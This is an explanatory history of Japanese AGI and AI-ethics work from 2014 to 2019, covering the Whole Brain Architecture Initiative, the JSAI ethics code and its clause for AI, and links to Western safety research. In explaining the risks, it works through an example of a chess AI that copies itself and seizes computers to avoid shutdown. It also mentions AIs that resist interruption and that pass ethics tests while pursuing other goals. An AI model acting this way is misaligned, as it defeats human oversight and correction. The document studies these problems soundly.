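# Japanese research communities on AGI safety and AI ethics before 2020

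## Who was involved, and what English-language safety research looked like at the time

Between 2014 and 2019, researchers and officials in Japan did a good deal of early work on the safety and ethics of advanced artificial intelligence. One group founded a non-profit to build a general AI modeled on the brain. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main academic society for AI researchers, wrote a professional code with a clause that applies to AI systems themselves. Two leaders of the non-profit published studies of what might happen once machines surpassed people, and the government drafted some of the world's first official AI principles.

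In the same years, a network of institutes, laboratories and donors, mostly in the US and UK, was studying how advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The two communities met in Tokyo in 2017 and endorsed a joint statement, and a few people were active in both, but neither community had much influence on the other.

### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can solve the wide range of problems a human can, including ones its designers did not foresee. Hiroshi Yamakawa, the best-known Japanese advocate of building AGI, emphasized this ability to handle unforeseen problems in *Full Transcript* (2017), a long interview with the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. He thought AGI might lead very quickly to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly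 every field, because an AGI could itself do AI research around the clock. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had allowed sixteen years between a machine as intelligent as one person and a machine as intelligent as all of humanity, while Yamakawa guessed the gap would be a few days or a few months.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, users or humanity intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Yamakawa warned his interviewers that a literal Japanese translation of the term, "survival risk", has different nuances and that Japanese people might not understand what they meant by it.

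Two more terms come from policy. ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social implications, and means studying a technology's effects while it is being developed. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, a critical history of the field, treats ELSI as the main method of Japanese AI ethics. Soft law means published but unenforceable guidelines that states or companies are expected to follow. The Japanese government's AI principles of these years were all soft law.

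### The third AI boom in Japan

Yutaka Matsuo, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Tokyo, divided the history of AI into three booms in his slides *Will AI surpass human intelligence?*, from around 2015. In his account, the first boom ran from 1956 through the 1960s, the second lasted through the 1980s, and the third began in 2013 with deep learning. "Winter years" followed each of the first two. During the second boom, Japan's industry ministry put 50 billion yen into the Fifth Generation computer project, an attempt to build machines for logical inference.

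Matsuo attributed the old failures to the need for people to study each problem and decide by hand which features a program should use, a step that deep learning promised to remove. Yamakawa had reached a similar view earlier. As a student in the 1980s, he could not accept the AI of the day, which tried to build intelligence by manipulating symbols, so he studied physics instead and returned to the field through neural networks in 1989. Little in either man's account suggests that the memory of the Fifth Generation made him wary of big goals, and the non-profit they helped to found had an official target of AGI by around 2030.

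They did worry about falling behind. In mid-2015 Yamakawa gave an interview, *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, to Dentsu-ho, a magazine of the advertising group Dentsu. He argued that Japan's strength in robots rested on carefully handcrafted control programs, and that rivals whose robots learned from data would soon overtake it permanently. He put Google's research budget at more than a trillion yen, funded by advertising profits that grew as its AI improved. Few Japanese companies had a business like that. Matsuo was more optimistic. Japan was ageing and short of farm workers, builders and carers, so it had good reason to want machines that could see and handle things. JSAI also had 3,500 members, compared with 7,000 for the AAAI, its equivalent in the much larger United States.

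The state was also funding AI. The national Artificial Intelligence Research Center opened in May 2015 with 77 people and had 461 by January 2018, according to its director (Tsujii 2018, *AI Collaborating with Humans in the Real World*). The research institute RIKEN opened its own AI centre in April 2016, and the government set up a strategic council for AI in the same month. Most of this money went to ordinary industrial uses such as factory robots, medical research and maps. AGI was a minority interest in Japan, as elsewhere.

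### The Japanese groups and the people who ran them

The AGI effort began in the summer of 2013, when Yamakawa, who had worked at Fujitsu's laboratories since 1992, started discussing brain-like AI with Matsuo and with Yuuji Ichisugi of AIST, a national research institute. On 19 December 2013 they held the first open seminar of their study group on Whole Brain Architecture (WBA), an approach to building AGI by connecting machine-learning modules according to the layout of the brain.

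The chairman of Dwango, an internet company that runs the video site Nico Nico Douga, came to the third session. He had reason to be interested, because Dwango had staged matches between computer programs and professional players of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, since 2010, and he had watched the professionals find it harder and harder to win. In October 2014 Dwango opened an AI laboratory, which Yamakawa directed until March 2019. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that Dwango meant the laboratory as a long-term investment.

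The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit, was founded in August 2015. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) describes its purpose as supporting research towards AI with human-like abilities by studying the brain's whole architecture. Roughly, Dwango's laboratory built things, while WBAI ran seminars and hackathons and shared software so that outsiders could build them too. Yamakawa chaired WBAI and Matsuo was a vice-chair. Koichi Takahashi, another of its leaders, took part in discussion groups on the ethics, law and economics of AI, and later wrote an analysis of whether one AI could dominate all others.

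The same people held posts at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). Matsuo edited its journal from 2012 to 2014 and chaired its ethics committee from 2014 to 2018, according to the Tokyo Forum (2019). Yamakawa was the journal's chief editor by 2017. He dated the committee's founding to May 2015, but JSAI (2017) gave 2014, which is probably right because it fits Matsuo's term as chair. The committee produced the society's ethical guidelines.

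Arisa Ema, also at the University of Tokyo, came from science and technology studies, which examines how research and society shape each other. In 2014, critics objected to the cover of JSAI's journal as sexist. Ema told the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada that the dispute led her and several colleagues to start a group called Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility. She joined the JSAI ethics committee in 2015 and, from 2018, sat on an AI governance study group under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC).

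Ryota Kanai ran Araya, a Tokyo start-up whose aim was artificial consciousness, according to Global Brain, one of its investors. He matters here mostly as a go-between. Kanai wrote that Araya and the University of Tokyo helped to organise the October 2017 meetings with British and American safety researchers, and that one stated goal was to link Japanese work with groups such as the Future of Life Institute. MIC put his report on the meetings, *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告*, on its website.

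Two government bodies played an important part. The first was the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications. In March 2017, it held a two-day international forum at the University of Tokyo on guidelines for developing AI, attended by about 200 people. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, followed in 2019 with its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. Academics sat on the panels that advised both bodies.

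The group was small, so agreement between a JSAI document and a WBAI document may show only that Matsuo or Yamakawa contributed to both.

### Safety research in English, 2014 to 2019

English-language safety research centred on the problem of a capable system pursuing a badly specified goal. Yamakawa explained it to Dentsu-ho with an example he credited to the American researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a machine's only goal is to win at chess. In a version with made-up numbers, the machine scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and it wins nine in ten of the games it finishes. If there is a one in ten chance that someone will switch it off during play, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If it can first copy itself to a computer where nobody will switch it off, its expected score rises to 0.9. Copying itself therefore serves the goal as written, and so does seizing more computers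 if extra computing power wins more games.

The programmers didn't ask for any of that. They wrote down "win" and left out everything else they cared about. The omission would have done no harm in a program that could only move pieces, but it becomes dangerous once the machine is capable enough to have other options. This can happen without the machine hating people. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, made this point in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), saying that robots will not revolt but will optimise whatever people tell them to.

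*Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought this worry to a wide readership. Bostrom argued that people must work out how to control such systems and give them suitable values before the systems surpass humans. The argument quickly reached Japan, where Yamakawa was repeating it with approval by mid-2015. Around 2011 or 2012, he had answered a survey by Bostrom's institute on when human-level AI would arrive, guessing 2023.

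In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers for a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the organisers. In one session, participants discussed what would happen if an AI began to improve itself rapidly, and whether anyone could contain it. The meeting gave the field credibility because leading AI researchers now shared a worry that many had left to philosophers. The participants' biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include nobody from a Japanese institution.

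That meeting produced an open letter and a list of research priorities, and the list served as an early technical agenda. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had a more mathematical agenda. Nate Soares worked there on corrigibility (whether a system will let people correct it or switch it off), value learning (how a system could learn what people want) and decision theory. Benja Fallenstein studied the logical puzzles that arise when an AI reasons about future versions of itself. Other researchers, whose work was closer to ordinary machine learning, tried to infer human preferences from behaviour or to build systems that detect situations their designers never anticipated. By 2017, staff from DeepMind and from OpenAI, an AI laboratory founded in late 2015, were speaking on panels about this work.

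A few rich people paid for much of this research. Days after the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on safe AI, most of it for technical work, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015). Nearly 300 teams applied. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 37 of them were to share about $7 million over up to three years, or roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, supplied $1,186,000. These sums were small compared with what companies were spending to make AI more capable, but they went directly to safety research, and applicants could come from anywhere in the world.

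The next big gathering was in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. The sponsors included Musk, Open Philanthropy and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Matsuo appears in the group photograph in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017). Participants discussed a draft list of principles in small groups, then voted, keeping only the 23 with at least 90% support. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sets these out under three headings. The five on research include funding for work on beneficial AI and cooperation to avoid a race that cuts corners on safety. Thirteen cover ethics and values, from privacy to alignment. The last five, on the longer term, call for planning against existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself, and superintelligence developed only "for the benefit of all humanity".

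Researchers at Asilomar disagreed about AI risk despite the 90% vote for the principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed them but then complained that the one against assuming upper limits on AI suggested an immediate danger from superhuman machines. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists with AI. Others at Asilomar thought that researchers should prepare for the most capable AI imaginable. English-language researchers were therefore no more united than Japanese ones, but they had donors who would pay people to work on alignment as a research problem, which Japan lacked.

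### Timeline, 2013 to 2019

- **December 2013:** The WBA study group holds its first open seminar.
- **2014:** JSAI sets up its ethics committee. Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. Dwango opens its AI laboratory in October.
- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute holds the Puerto Rico meeting, and Musk gives $10 million.
- **August 2015:** Yamakawa and colleagues found WBAI.
- **April 2016:** The Japanese government creates its strategic council for AI.
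- **January 2017:** The Asilomar meeting agrees on 23 principles.
- **February 2017:** The JSAI ethics committee presents the society's ethical guidelines.
- **March 2017:** MIC holds its international forum in Tokyo, and the government publishes an AI technology strategy.
- **October 2017:** Japanese, British and American researchers meet in Tokyo.
- **2018:** Takahashi publishes his analysis of whether one AI could dominate.
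- **2019:** The Cabinet Office releases its Social Principles. Yamakawa leaves Dwango's laboratory and publishes a model of a peaceful society of AI agents.

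## The JSAI code of ethics and its clause for AI systems

### From a journal cover to an ethics committee

The dispute that drew Arisa Ema into AI ethics began in December 2013, when JSAI released the cover of its January 2014 journal. Earlier covers had dense text and complicated diagrams. The society wanted more readers, so it ran a public competition, which received about 100 ideas, according to Business Standard (2014). The winner was a drawing of a young woman holding a broom, with a thick cable in her back.

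Many people on social media called the picture sexist. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, the anthropologist James Wright quotes Jennifer Robertson's complaint that it equated women with housework. The robot was also holding a book, which Robertson took to imply that learning distracts women from their chores. JSAI apologised on 9 January (*Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover*, 2014). In March the journal ran a special feature on the controversy, which included *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design* by Ikeda and Yamasaki (2014), two scholars of visual representation. A year later, *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Osawa, 2015) presented a new design and summarised the arguments.

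Wright credits Ema with persuading the society to set up an ethics committee during the backlash. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the committee, gave a different reason at a public panel in May 2017. According to JSAI's Japanese record of the panel, *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論」* (2017), he said the society created the committee because public attention to AI was growing. Both accounts may well be true, but the choice between them affects how bad the committee's later silence about sexism looks.

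A 2016 article by all nine members confirms that the committee dates from 2014. Yamakawa's date of May 2015 probably comes from that month's issue of the journal, in which seven of the members introduced the committee.

JSAI's slides *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* (2016) list the committee's nine members as of June 2016. Five were computer scientists: Matsuo, Toyoaki Nishida, Koichi Hori, Hideaki Takeda and Hiromitsu Hattori. The others were Ema, the science writer Katsue Nagakura, the business consultant Makoto Shiono and the science-fiction novelist Satoshi Hase. (Wright names the novelist as Taiyo Fujii, but the society's own lists give Hase.) None of the nine was a legal scholar or a professional ethicist, although ethics specialists did comment on a draft. A member of the public raised this absence in 2017.

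According to the slides, the members thought a code was urgent because AI was booming and they feared that people outside the field would put out a hasty "three laws of AI" for political or marketing purposes. They first tried to define AI ethics but failed because they could not agree on what AI was. They then started with the conduct of researchers, which was more manageable.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

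The committee took a ten-article draft, JSAI's *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* (2016), to the annual conference in June 2016. It collected comments there and online, and finished revising the draft in December. Matsuo told the panel that the board of directors then rejected the code at least once. Takeda added that the board had changed "should" to "strive to" in places so that the articles would not create obligations. JSAI announced the board's approval on 28 February 2017.

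Some of the changes improved the code. Under the draft, researchers were to "enlighten" society and argue back when the public held mistaken beliefs about AI. In the final version, they are to learn from society as well as explain things to it. The committee also weakened the code by dropping the duties to repair unintended harm and to confront people who misuse AI and demand an explanation.

The draft had no article on safety and control, and none requiring AI to follow the code. But its privacy article covered "systems that contain AI" as well as researchers, so the draft already included a limited form of the idea of placing duties on machines.

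Between the draft and the final text, the members published their joint article, and *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016) reported that most experts on the committee doubted that AI itself posed a risk, because nobody knew how to build an AI that could rewrite itself into something better. They thought human misuse was a more realistic danger and worried in particular about chatbots that could make people buy things, do wrong or fall in love.

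They took seriously, however, an analysis by Dario Amodei and colleagues of how accidents happen when designers specify the wrong goal or train a system on too little data, and work at DeepMind on systems that do not learn to avoid interruption. The members wrote that even specialists would find both convincing. They also cited Bostrom, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The members therefore knew the English-language literature, and an article on safety and control appeared in their code within months. The timing suggests a connection, though Matsuo's account of the drafting does not mention one.

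### The nine articles

*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, the official English translation of JSAI's code, lists eight sets of duties for the society's members and then addresses AI.

1. Contribute to peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, protect human rights, respect cultural diversity and remove threats to human safety.
2. Respect laws, intellectual property and contracts, and never use AI with the intention of harming others.
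3. Respect privacy and handle personal information lawfully.
4. Be fair, recognise that AI may create new inequality, and try to make it equally available to everyone.
5. Recognise the need for AI to be safe, and take responsibility for keeping it under control.
6. Act with integrity, avoid false or unclear claims, and explain honestly what AI systems cannot do.
7. Check the effects of the AI they develop, warn society of potential dangers and try to prevent misuse.
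8. Help society to understand AI, learn from society's many views, and keep improving their own abilities.
9. AI must follow the same policies as the society's members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

Most of these, apart from the last, would suit almost any technical profession. Matsuo (2017) acknowledged this, describing the code as "expressing what is obvious".

The English version of JSAI's code promises more than the Japanese original, *人工知能学会 倫理指針* (2017). In English, members "need to eliminate" threats to human safety, while in Japanese they strive to. The English also states that people who report misuse "shall" suffer no loss, while in Japanese members strive to ensure this. The English matches the June 2016 draft on both points, so the translators may have worked from a version that predated the board's changes.

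Article 5 comes closest to the concerns of English-language safety researchers. Members are to pay constant attention to safety and controllability, protect confidential information and give users the information they need. But the committee did not define control, which could mean building a car whose brakes always work or a superintelligence that lets people switch it off, a far harder engineering problem. The committee also did not say what members should do if they could not control a system they were building.

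The May 2017 panel suggests that many of the researchers did not seriously consider stopping AI development. A guest asked whether engineers should build a dangerous technology just because they can. Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher, answered that engineers could not say they would refuse to build something possible, but that they had to build it properly. Hattori largely agreed, and Yamakawa thought it almost impossible to halt AI development. Takeda was more self-critical. He said that he too builds what is possible and hopes it will do good, but that this reasoning is probably an excuse, since nobody knows in advance whether it will. He suggested that researchers might one day have to write down and assess the possible harms of their own work.

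Article 7 has more force, because even in the softer Japanese version members "must" warn of potential dangers. This is one of the stronger duties left after the board's editing. The protection for people who speak up is narrower than the duty, because it covers only those who discover or report misuse. An engineer who finds that a company's AI is dangerous even when everybody uses it as intended has to warn the public, but the protection does not obviously apply. The committee also named no office to receive such warnings, and a learned society cannot stop an employer from firing someone.

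### What Article 9 would require of a machine

Article 9 applies only to an AI that is to join society in some sense. An AI that remains a tool has no duties under the article, and the people who make and use it are still responsible for it. An AI must follow the code to join society, but the committee did not promise that an AI that did so would be accepted, or decide who would judge the case. Hori told the panel that it was up to society as a whole to agree on whether AI is humanity's equal, inferior or superior.

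An AI would have difficulty complying with the other eight articles, because the committee wrote them for people. If an AI designed software for a hospital, programmers could enforce parts of Article 3 by restricting which patient records it could open. Article 6 would require it to know the limits of its abilities and describe them truthfully. Article 7 would require it to check the effects of its software and warn the public of any danger, even if the hospital wanted to keep quiet. Article 2 would forbid it to use AI with the intention of harming anyone, which makes sense only if the machine has intentions.

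Two of the duties fit badly with safety when an AI follows them. Article 8 calls for constant self-improvement, which is admirable in an engineer, but the Asilomar principles, agreed a month earlier, call for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. An AI that took Article 7 seriously might go over its owner's head, while Article 5 is about keeping AI under control. The committee did not rank the articles, so the code does not settle which should take priority.

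Isaac Asimov ranked the laws for robots in his science fiction. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Matsuo compared Article 9 to these laws because both apply to the things researchers make. At the panel, he added that if an AI covered by the article built another AI, the second would also have to comply.

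The JSAI clause has little else in common with Asimov's laws. Asimov's engineers build the laws into every robot, whereas the JSAI committee set a standard for admission to society. The committee also left out obedience, which is central to the design of Asimov's servant robots, and gave AI the same duties as a human professional, including the duty to speak up. It began by worrying about somebody else's hasty three laws and ended up citing Asimov's, but its own clause is much less like a set of commands than his laws are.

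Article 9 also differs from technical work on alignment. It describes how an AI should behave, but not how to make it behave that way or check that it does, which were the two problems alignment researchers were working on. Omohundro's chess example shows why a description isn't enough, and "the public interest" is much harder to write down as a goal than winning at chess.

The Japanese wording raises a further difficulty because, taken literally, it requires that an AI be *able* to comply. A very capable system could understand every article and still pursue some other goal, and much of the worry about superintelligence concerns this possibility. This may be reading too much into a verb ending, since the committee was not writing a technical specification. Still, an examiner who tested only whether an AI knew the right answers would fail to detect a dangerous system that knew them but did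 not act on them.

Yamakawa made the link to alignment at the panel. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can turn means into ends, much as a child comes to value money. An AI that learns this way may therefore develop goals of its own even if people designed its original one. He proposed kill switches at several levels, ways of detecting dangerous subgoals, and techniques to stop such subgoals from forming. He thought the last of these led back to Article 9 and the problem of giving AI something like human ethics. Researchers in Berkeley and Oxford were studying much the same problem. However, Yamakawa was a guest on the panel, and the code contains nothing so specific.

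### How the committee members read it

The members had different reasons for wanting the clause. Nishida, who had pushed for it, was thinking about self-driving cars and programs that trade with people's money. Laws and customs developed around dealings between humans, so he saw some use in giving AI a legal status, perhaps like that of a company. Hase argued that people cannot at present define a standard more ethical than the human one, so AI should meet the human one, and that the committee might rewrite the article if AI ever became more ethical than people. He also thought that an AI unable to explain itself could hardly become a member of society.

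The sharpest questions came from Danit Gal, outreach chair of the AI ethics initiative at the IEEE, an international engineers' association. Gal praised the committee for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, but doubted that people could imitate human intelligence without understanding it and then expect the imitation to be as accountable as a person. According to JSAI's English summary, Gal also asked whether an AI that Japanese people saw as a partner should have rights as well as duties. The code does not address such rights. Nishida replied that a partner should have freedom of expression because it might have something better to say than people do.

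Matsuo did not claim to have an answer, but he pointed to Astro Boy and Japan's tradition of myriad gods as reasons why Japanese people might accept AI as a partner. His main point was that Article 9 was meant to puzzle readers, so that they would wonder whether a machine could follow a code of ethics at all and become curious about both the technology and ethics. He had written in February that the clause was "intended to create such a discussion". The objection that it has no method or test is correct, but the committee was not trying to supply either. The clause served its intended purpose that evening, when it prompted much of the debate.

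### Wright's criticism

Wright objects to the code as a whole. He argues that a row over sexism led to the committee, and that its guidelines at first seemed likely to bring concrete action to prevent another. But he notes that the final text "made no mention of sexism or gender discrimination". He thinks the committee treated public concern as a misunderstanding that better communication would clear up, when critics had a legitimate complaint about the profession. He argues that talk of future AI citizens made this easier, because engineers could discuss the ethics of machines that didn't exist and ignore discrimination in their own field.

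Matsuo's statement supports much of this. It approvingly quotes a remark that the public needs to know researchers "are not mad scientists". Wright attributes the remark to a committee member, but Matsuo credits Shun Tutiya, a panelist at the 2016 open discussion. Wright's error hardly matters, because Matsuo said Tutiya had accurately described the committee's intentions, which plainly included reassuring the public.

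The lack of any mention of gender looks worse in light of the 2016 draft, whose article on fairness ruled out discrimination by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability. The final version has a general commitment to fairness but no list. The committee removed the list after showing it to the public, and Matsuo did not explain why in his statement.

Wright is less persuasive on the committee's attitude to the public. The committee's stated purpose was to hear "the various voices in society" and learn from them, and it replaced the draft's article on enlightening people with one on dialogue. It published its drafts, and about half the audience at the 2017 panel came from outside the society. If Matsuo was right that growing interest in AI led to the committee, the committee never promised to deal with the cover, which the journal had already addressed separately. Even so,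 critics of the cover had taught the society an unusually clear lesson about itself, and the code does not record it. JSAI's *【開催報告】シンポジウム「AI研究コミュニティのダイバーシティ＆インクルージョン」* (2021) records a symposium on diversity and inclusion among AI researchers, but this came four years after the code.

### No enforcement, and what came next

Matsuo wrote that the committee had "no pressing plan" to check whether papers or research projects followed the code, though it would consider a practical process if most members and the public wanted one. When somebody asked at the 2017 panel whether the code would restrict research, he said that of course it would not, because JSAI was a free place. Nishida was slightly uncomfortable with that answer. He did not want regulation, but he thought a guideline that constrained nobody, even in their own minds, was not quite right.

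After the code was approved, the committee spent much of its effort on documents from other organisations. In spring 2017 researchers met in Japan to discuss *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 138-page IEEE report, and JSAI's *IEEE Workshop in Japan* (2017) set out their individual comments without trying to merge them. The May panel included video messages from the IEEE and from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which presented the Asilomar principles. JSAI confirmed that it would work with both organisations, so by mid-2017 the committee had direct contact with FLI, one of the main institutions in English-language safety research.

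At the same panel, Ema compared the documents then in circulation. According to JSAI's record of the talk, she distinguished three topics: research ethics (how scientists behave), AI ethics (rules for AI and its effects on society), and "ethical AI" (machines that act morally). She placed the society's code mostly under research ethics, with Article 9 as the exception. The Future of Life Institute and the IEEE had covered more of AI ethics and had also touched on ethical AI, including AGI.

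Matsuo ended the evening by saying he hoped to move on to national security and the autonomy of AI. The main follow-up on record was another series of workshops on the IEEE report. *Design dialogue and community to discuss IEEE "Ethically Aligned Design"* (Ema, Nagakura and Kudo, 2018) describes six of them, which brought together AI researchers, social scientists, companies and policymakers. The workshops helped to build a network but produced no test for Article 9 and no procedure for Article 7.

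JSAI does not appear to have revised the code since 2017. Several of the same experts later advised the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which drew on the committee's work in setting its own agenda. The ministry's principles shared much with the society's, including privacy, security and accountability, but as Wright points out, its advisers dropped the idea that AI itself should follow them.

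## How the Whole Brain Architecture project planned to build AGI

While Matsuo's committee was writing rules for an AI that might one day join society, he and Yamakawa were helping to run WBAI, which wanted such an AI to be built.

### The central hypothesis

Roughly, the neocortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) handles perception, language and planning, the hippocampus handles memory for events and places, the basal ganglia help to choose actions, and the amygdala reacts to threats and rewards. The WBA hypothesis is that a machine-learning module can approximate what each part of the brain does, and that connecting the modules as the brain connects its parts will produce a generally intelligent system. Yamakawa (2021) gives the fullest account of the approach in *The whole brain architecture approach*, where he treats the hypothesis as a premise and does not try to prove it.

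He thought some of the modules already existed. In 2017 he told the Future of Life Institute that neural networks had overtaken the brain's visual system at recognising objects, that reinforcement learning matched the basal ganglia, and that researchers were making progress in modelling the cerebellum as a perceptron, a simple early kind of neural network. He also thought deep learning could partially explain about half of what the neocortex's 14 billion neurons do. He estimated, "for argument's sake", that the whole job was one-third done.

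That was generous, since "partially explain" can still leave a great deal unexplained. Yamakawa's main point was that researchers now needed an architecture to join two kinds of skill. Older AI programs could do "adult" tasks such as logic, and deep learning had added the "child" skills of recognising things and moving about.

### Why copying the brain should make the search easier

Suppose an engineer wants to build a general intelligence out of ten modules, with twenty algorithms to choose from for each. That gives 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion. The engineer must also choose which of the ninety possible one-way connections between modules to include, which gives 2⁹⁰ wiring diagrams, or about 10²⁷. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of these designs. But if brain anatomy settled the wiring and neuroscience narrowed each module to three plausible algorithms, only 3¹⁰ designs,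 or 59,049, would remain.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Yamakawa's argument that using the brain as a guide can shrink the "design space". A smaller space helps only if it still contains a design that works, and the brain is a good guide because it is already a general intelligence. However, an engineer who copies the wiring but misunderstands what the parts compute may discard the working designs along with the bad ones.

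Yamakawa gave the Future of Life Institute further reasons for basing AGI on the brain. Programmers usually start from a goal and break it down into functions, which is hard for a machine meant to handle unforeseen problems. The brain provides a ready-made list of parts. It also gives people who disagree about theories of intelligence a common reference, so many of them can work on the same machine and no single company is likely to own it. He also expected that a brain-like AI would more easily share human values.

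This approach differs from whole brain emulation, though people easily confuse the two. Emulation means copying a brain's physical processes so closely that the copy behaves like the original. WBAI's session at a 2015 conference on brain-inspired AI closed with a panel called "Is WBA whole brain simulation?" In 2017, Yamakawa said he wanted the brain only as a "coarse reference". In his 2021 paper, he accepted that emulation could very possibly reproduce human-like intelligence if scientists fully understood the physical processes. But they could not yet record a whole brain's activity in enough detail, and even a good recording would not show what the activity was for. WBA requires much less information, namely which parts of the brain connect to which and a reasonable guess about what each part does.

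WBA also differs from training one large network on more and more data, which is how companies built large language models. The designers of such a model choose a fairly uniform network and let a division of labour emerge in training, whereas WBAI wanted to fix it in advance. Yamakawa doubted that any single theory could support the whole of intelligence. He also thought that a computer search for a good design would, for the time being, take more computing power than researchers could easily get.

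### Seminars, hackathons and software before 2020

Much of WBAI's early work was recruiting and teaching. It held a seminar every other month, with speakers from neuroscience, machine learning and related fields. By 2017, the seminar's Facebook group had over 4,300 members. A smaller group of developers talked on Slack and met every two weeks.

The hackathons produced small models of particular brain functions. Takeshi Itoh, Ayaka Kato and Jumpei Ukita won the first hackathon with a model of how place cells develop. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In April 2016 Dwango's laboratory held a hackathon with around 150 participants, according to *AGI in Japan, 2016* (2016), a blog post by a WBAI insider. Another hackathon that July was about networks that learn by predicting their next input, and the 2018 annual hackathon was about controlling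 an agent's gaze.

WBAI and Dwango also built shared software. BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture) connects machine-learning modules and runs them together, allowing for the brain's parts not working in step. Life in Silico is a virtual world in which an AI agent can learn by acting. Researchers presented BriCA and a learning environment based on a game engine at a neural-network conference in 2016, where WBA had two sessions with ten papers. The field was so small that Yamakawa wrote or co-wrote five of the ten, according to the programme from the Asia Pacific Neural Network Society (APNNS). One of the other five, on a gauge theory of "quantum brain dynamics", had no obvious connection to machine-learning modules.

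According to the insider's post, WBAI could not find enough researchers in Japan and had been looking for collaborators abroad. Its members had talked with foreign AGI researchers about founding an organisation to counterbalance companies such as Google, but the launch of OpenAI seems to have ended those talks. WBAI's members also worried that DeepMind would reach AGI first by a similar route, and the insider had written a memo about how this might happen by 2018. WBAI therefore paid more attention to hobbyist engineers and to popularising AI.

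*AGI in Japan, 2016* acknowledges that WBAI had not yet developed the basic brain-like architecture that was supposed to be the core of its approach. Three years after the first seminar, it had a community and some tools. Members had started work on a blueprint for the architecture by 2019. In March of that year, Dwango closed its laboratory because the company was doing badly, and WBAI, which had its office there, had to move.

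Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that WBAI's target of AGI by around 2030 was the average of estimates by people involved in the organisation. He added that an organisation promoting AGI was not going to say that it might take a hundred years. People who join such a group probably expect AGI sooner than other researchers do, so the average is better evidence of their hopes than of when AGI would arrive.

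### The blueprint of 2021

WBAI's members worked out most of the formal method after 2019, and Yamakawa set it out in 2021. He split the work in two, partly because few people both understand neuroscience well and can write the software, and because no one person can keep track of the whole brain. People who know neuroscience prepare a standard specification, the brain reference architecture, and programmers build from it without having to read the neuroscience.

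One half of the specification is the brain information flow, a map of the brain's anatomy as a directed graph, or a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a "circuit", any piece of the brain from a small patch to the entire visual cortex. Each arrow is a "connection", a bundle of the long fibres that carry signals from one circuit to another. An entry can include the species, the number of cells, the chemicals they use to signal, whether they excite or inhibit other cells, and the supporting papers. The map does not depend on any particular task, so programmers can reuse it.

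The smallest circuit on the map is usually a "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of the same type in the same place. A receiving neuron can chemically recognise the type of neuron contacting it, but it responds to all members of one uniform circuit alike, so the group can serve as a single variable in a program. Yamakawa chose this level of detail because whole organs are too coarse to reproduce behaviour, while including the chemistry inside each neuron would make the software far more complicated and computationally demanding. In 2017 he had expected a design at about this level to need hundreds of modules.

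The other half of the specification is a set of hypothetical component diagrams. Software engineers use component diagrams to show what each part of a program does and what information the parts exchange. In Yamakawa's version, each component must correspond to a circuit on the anatomical map, and the links between components must match real connections. He called the diagrams hypothetical because the brain may not work that way. One circuit can have several diagrams, even contradictory ones.

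### The basal ganglia as a worked example

Yamakawa illustrated the method with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and a well-known theory that they carry out actor-critic reinforcement learning. In this kind of learning, an "actor" chooses what to do and a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect. After each step, the system compares what happened with what the critic expected. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

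δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, and V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate of the total future reward from there. The system acts, receives an immediate reward rₜ₊₁ and arrives in a new situation sₜ₊₁, whose estimated value is V(sₜ₊₁). The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The error δₜ (delta) is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse.

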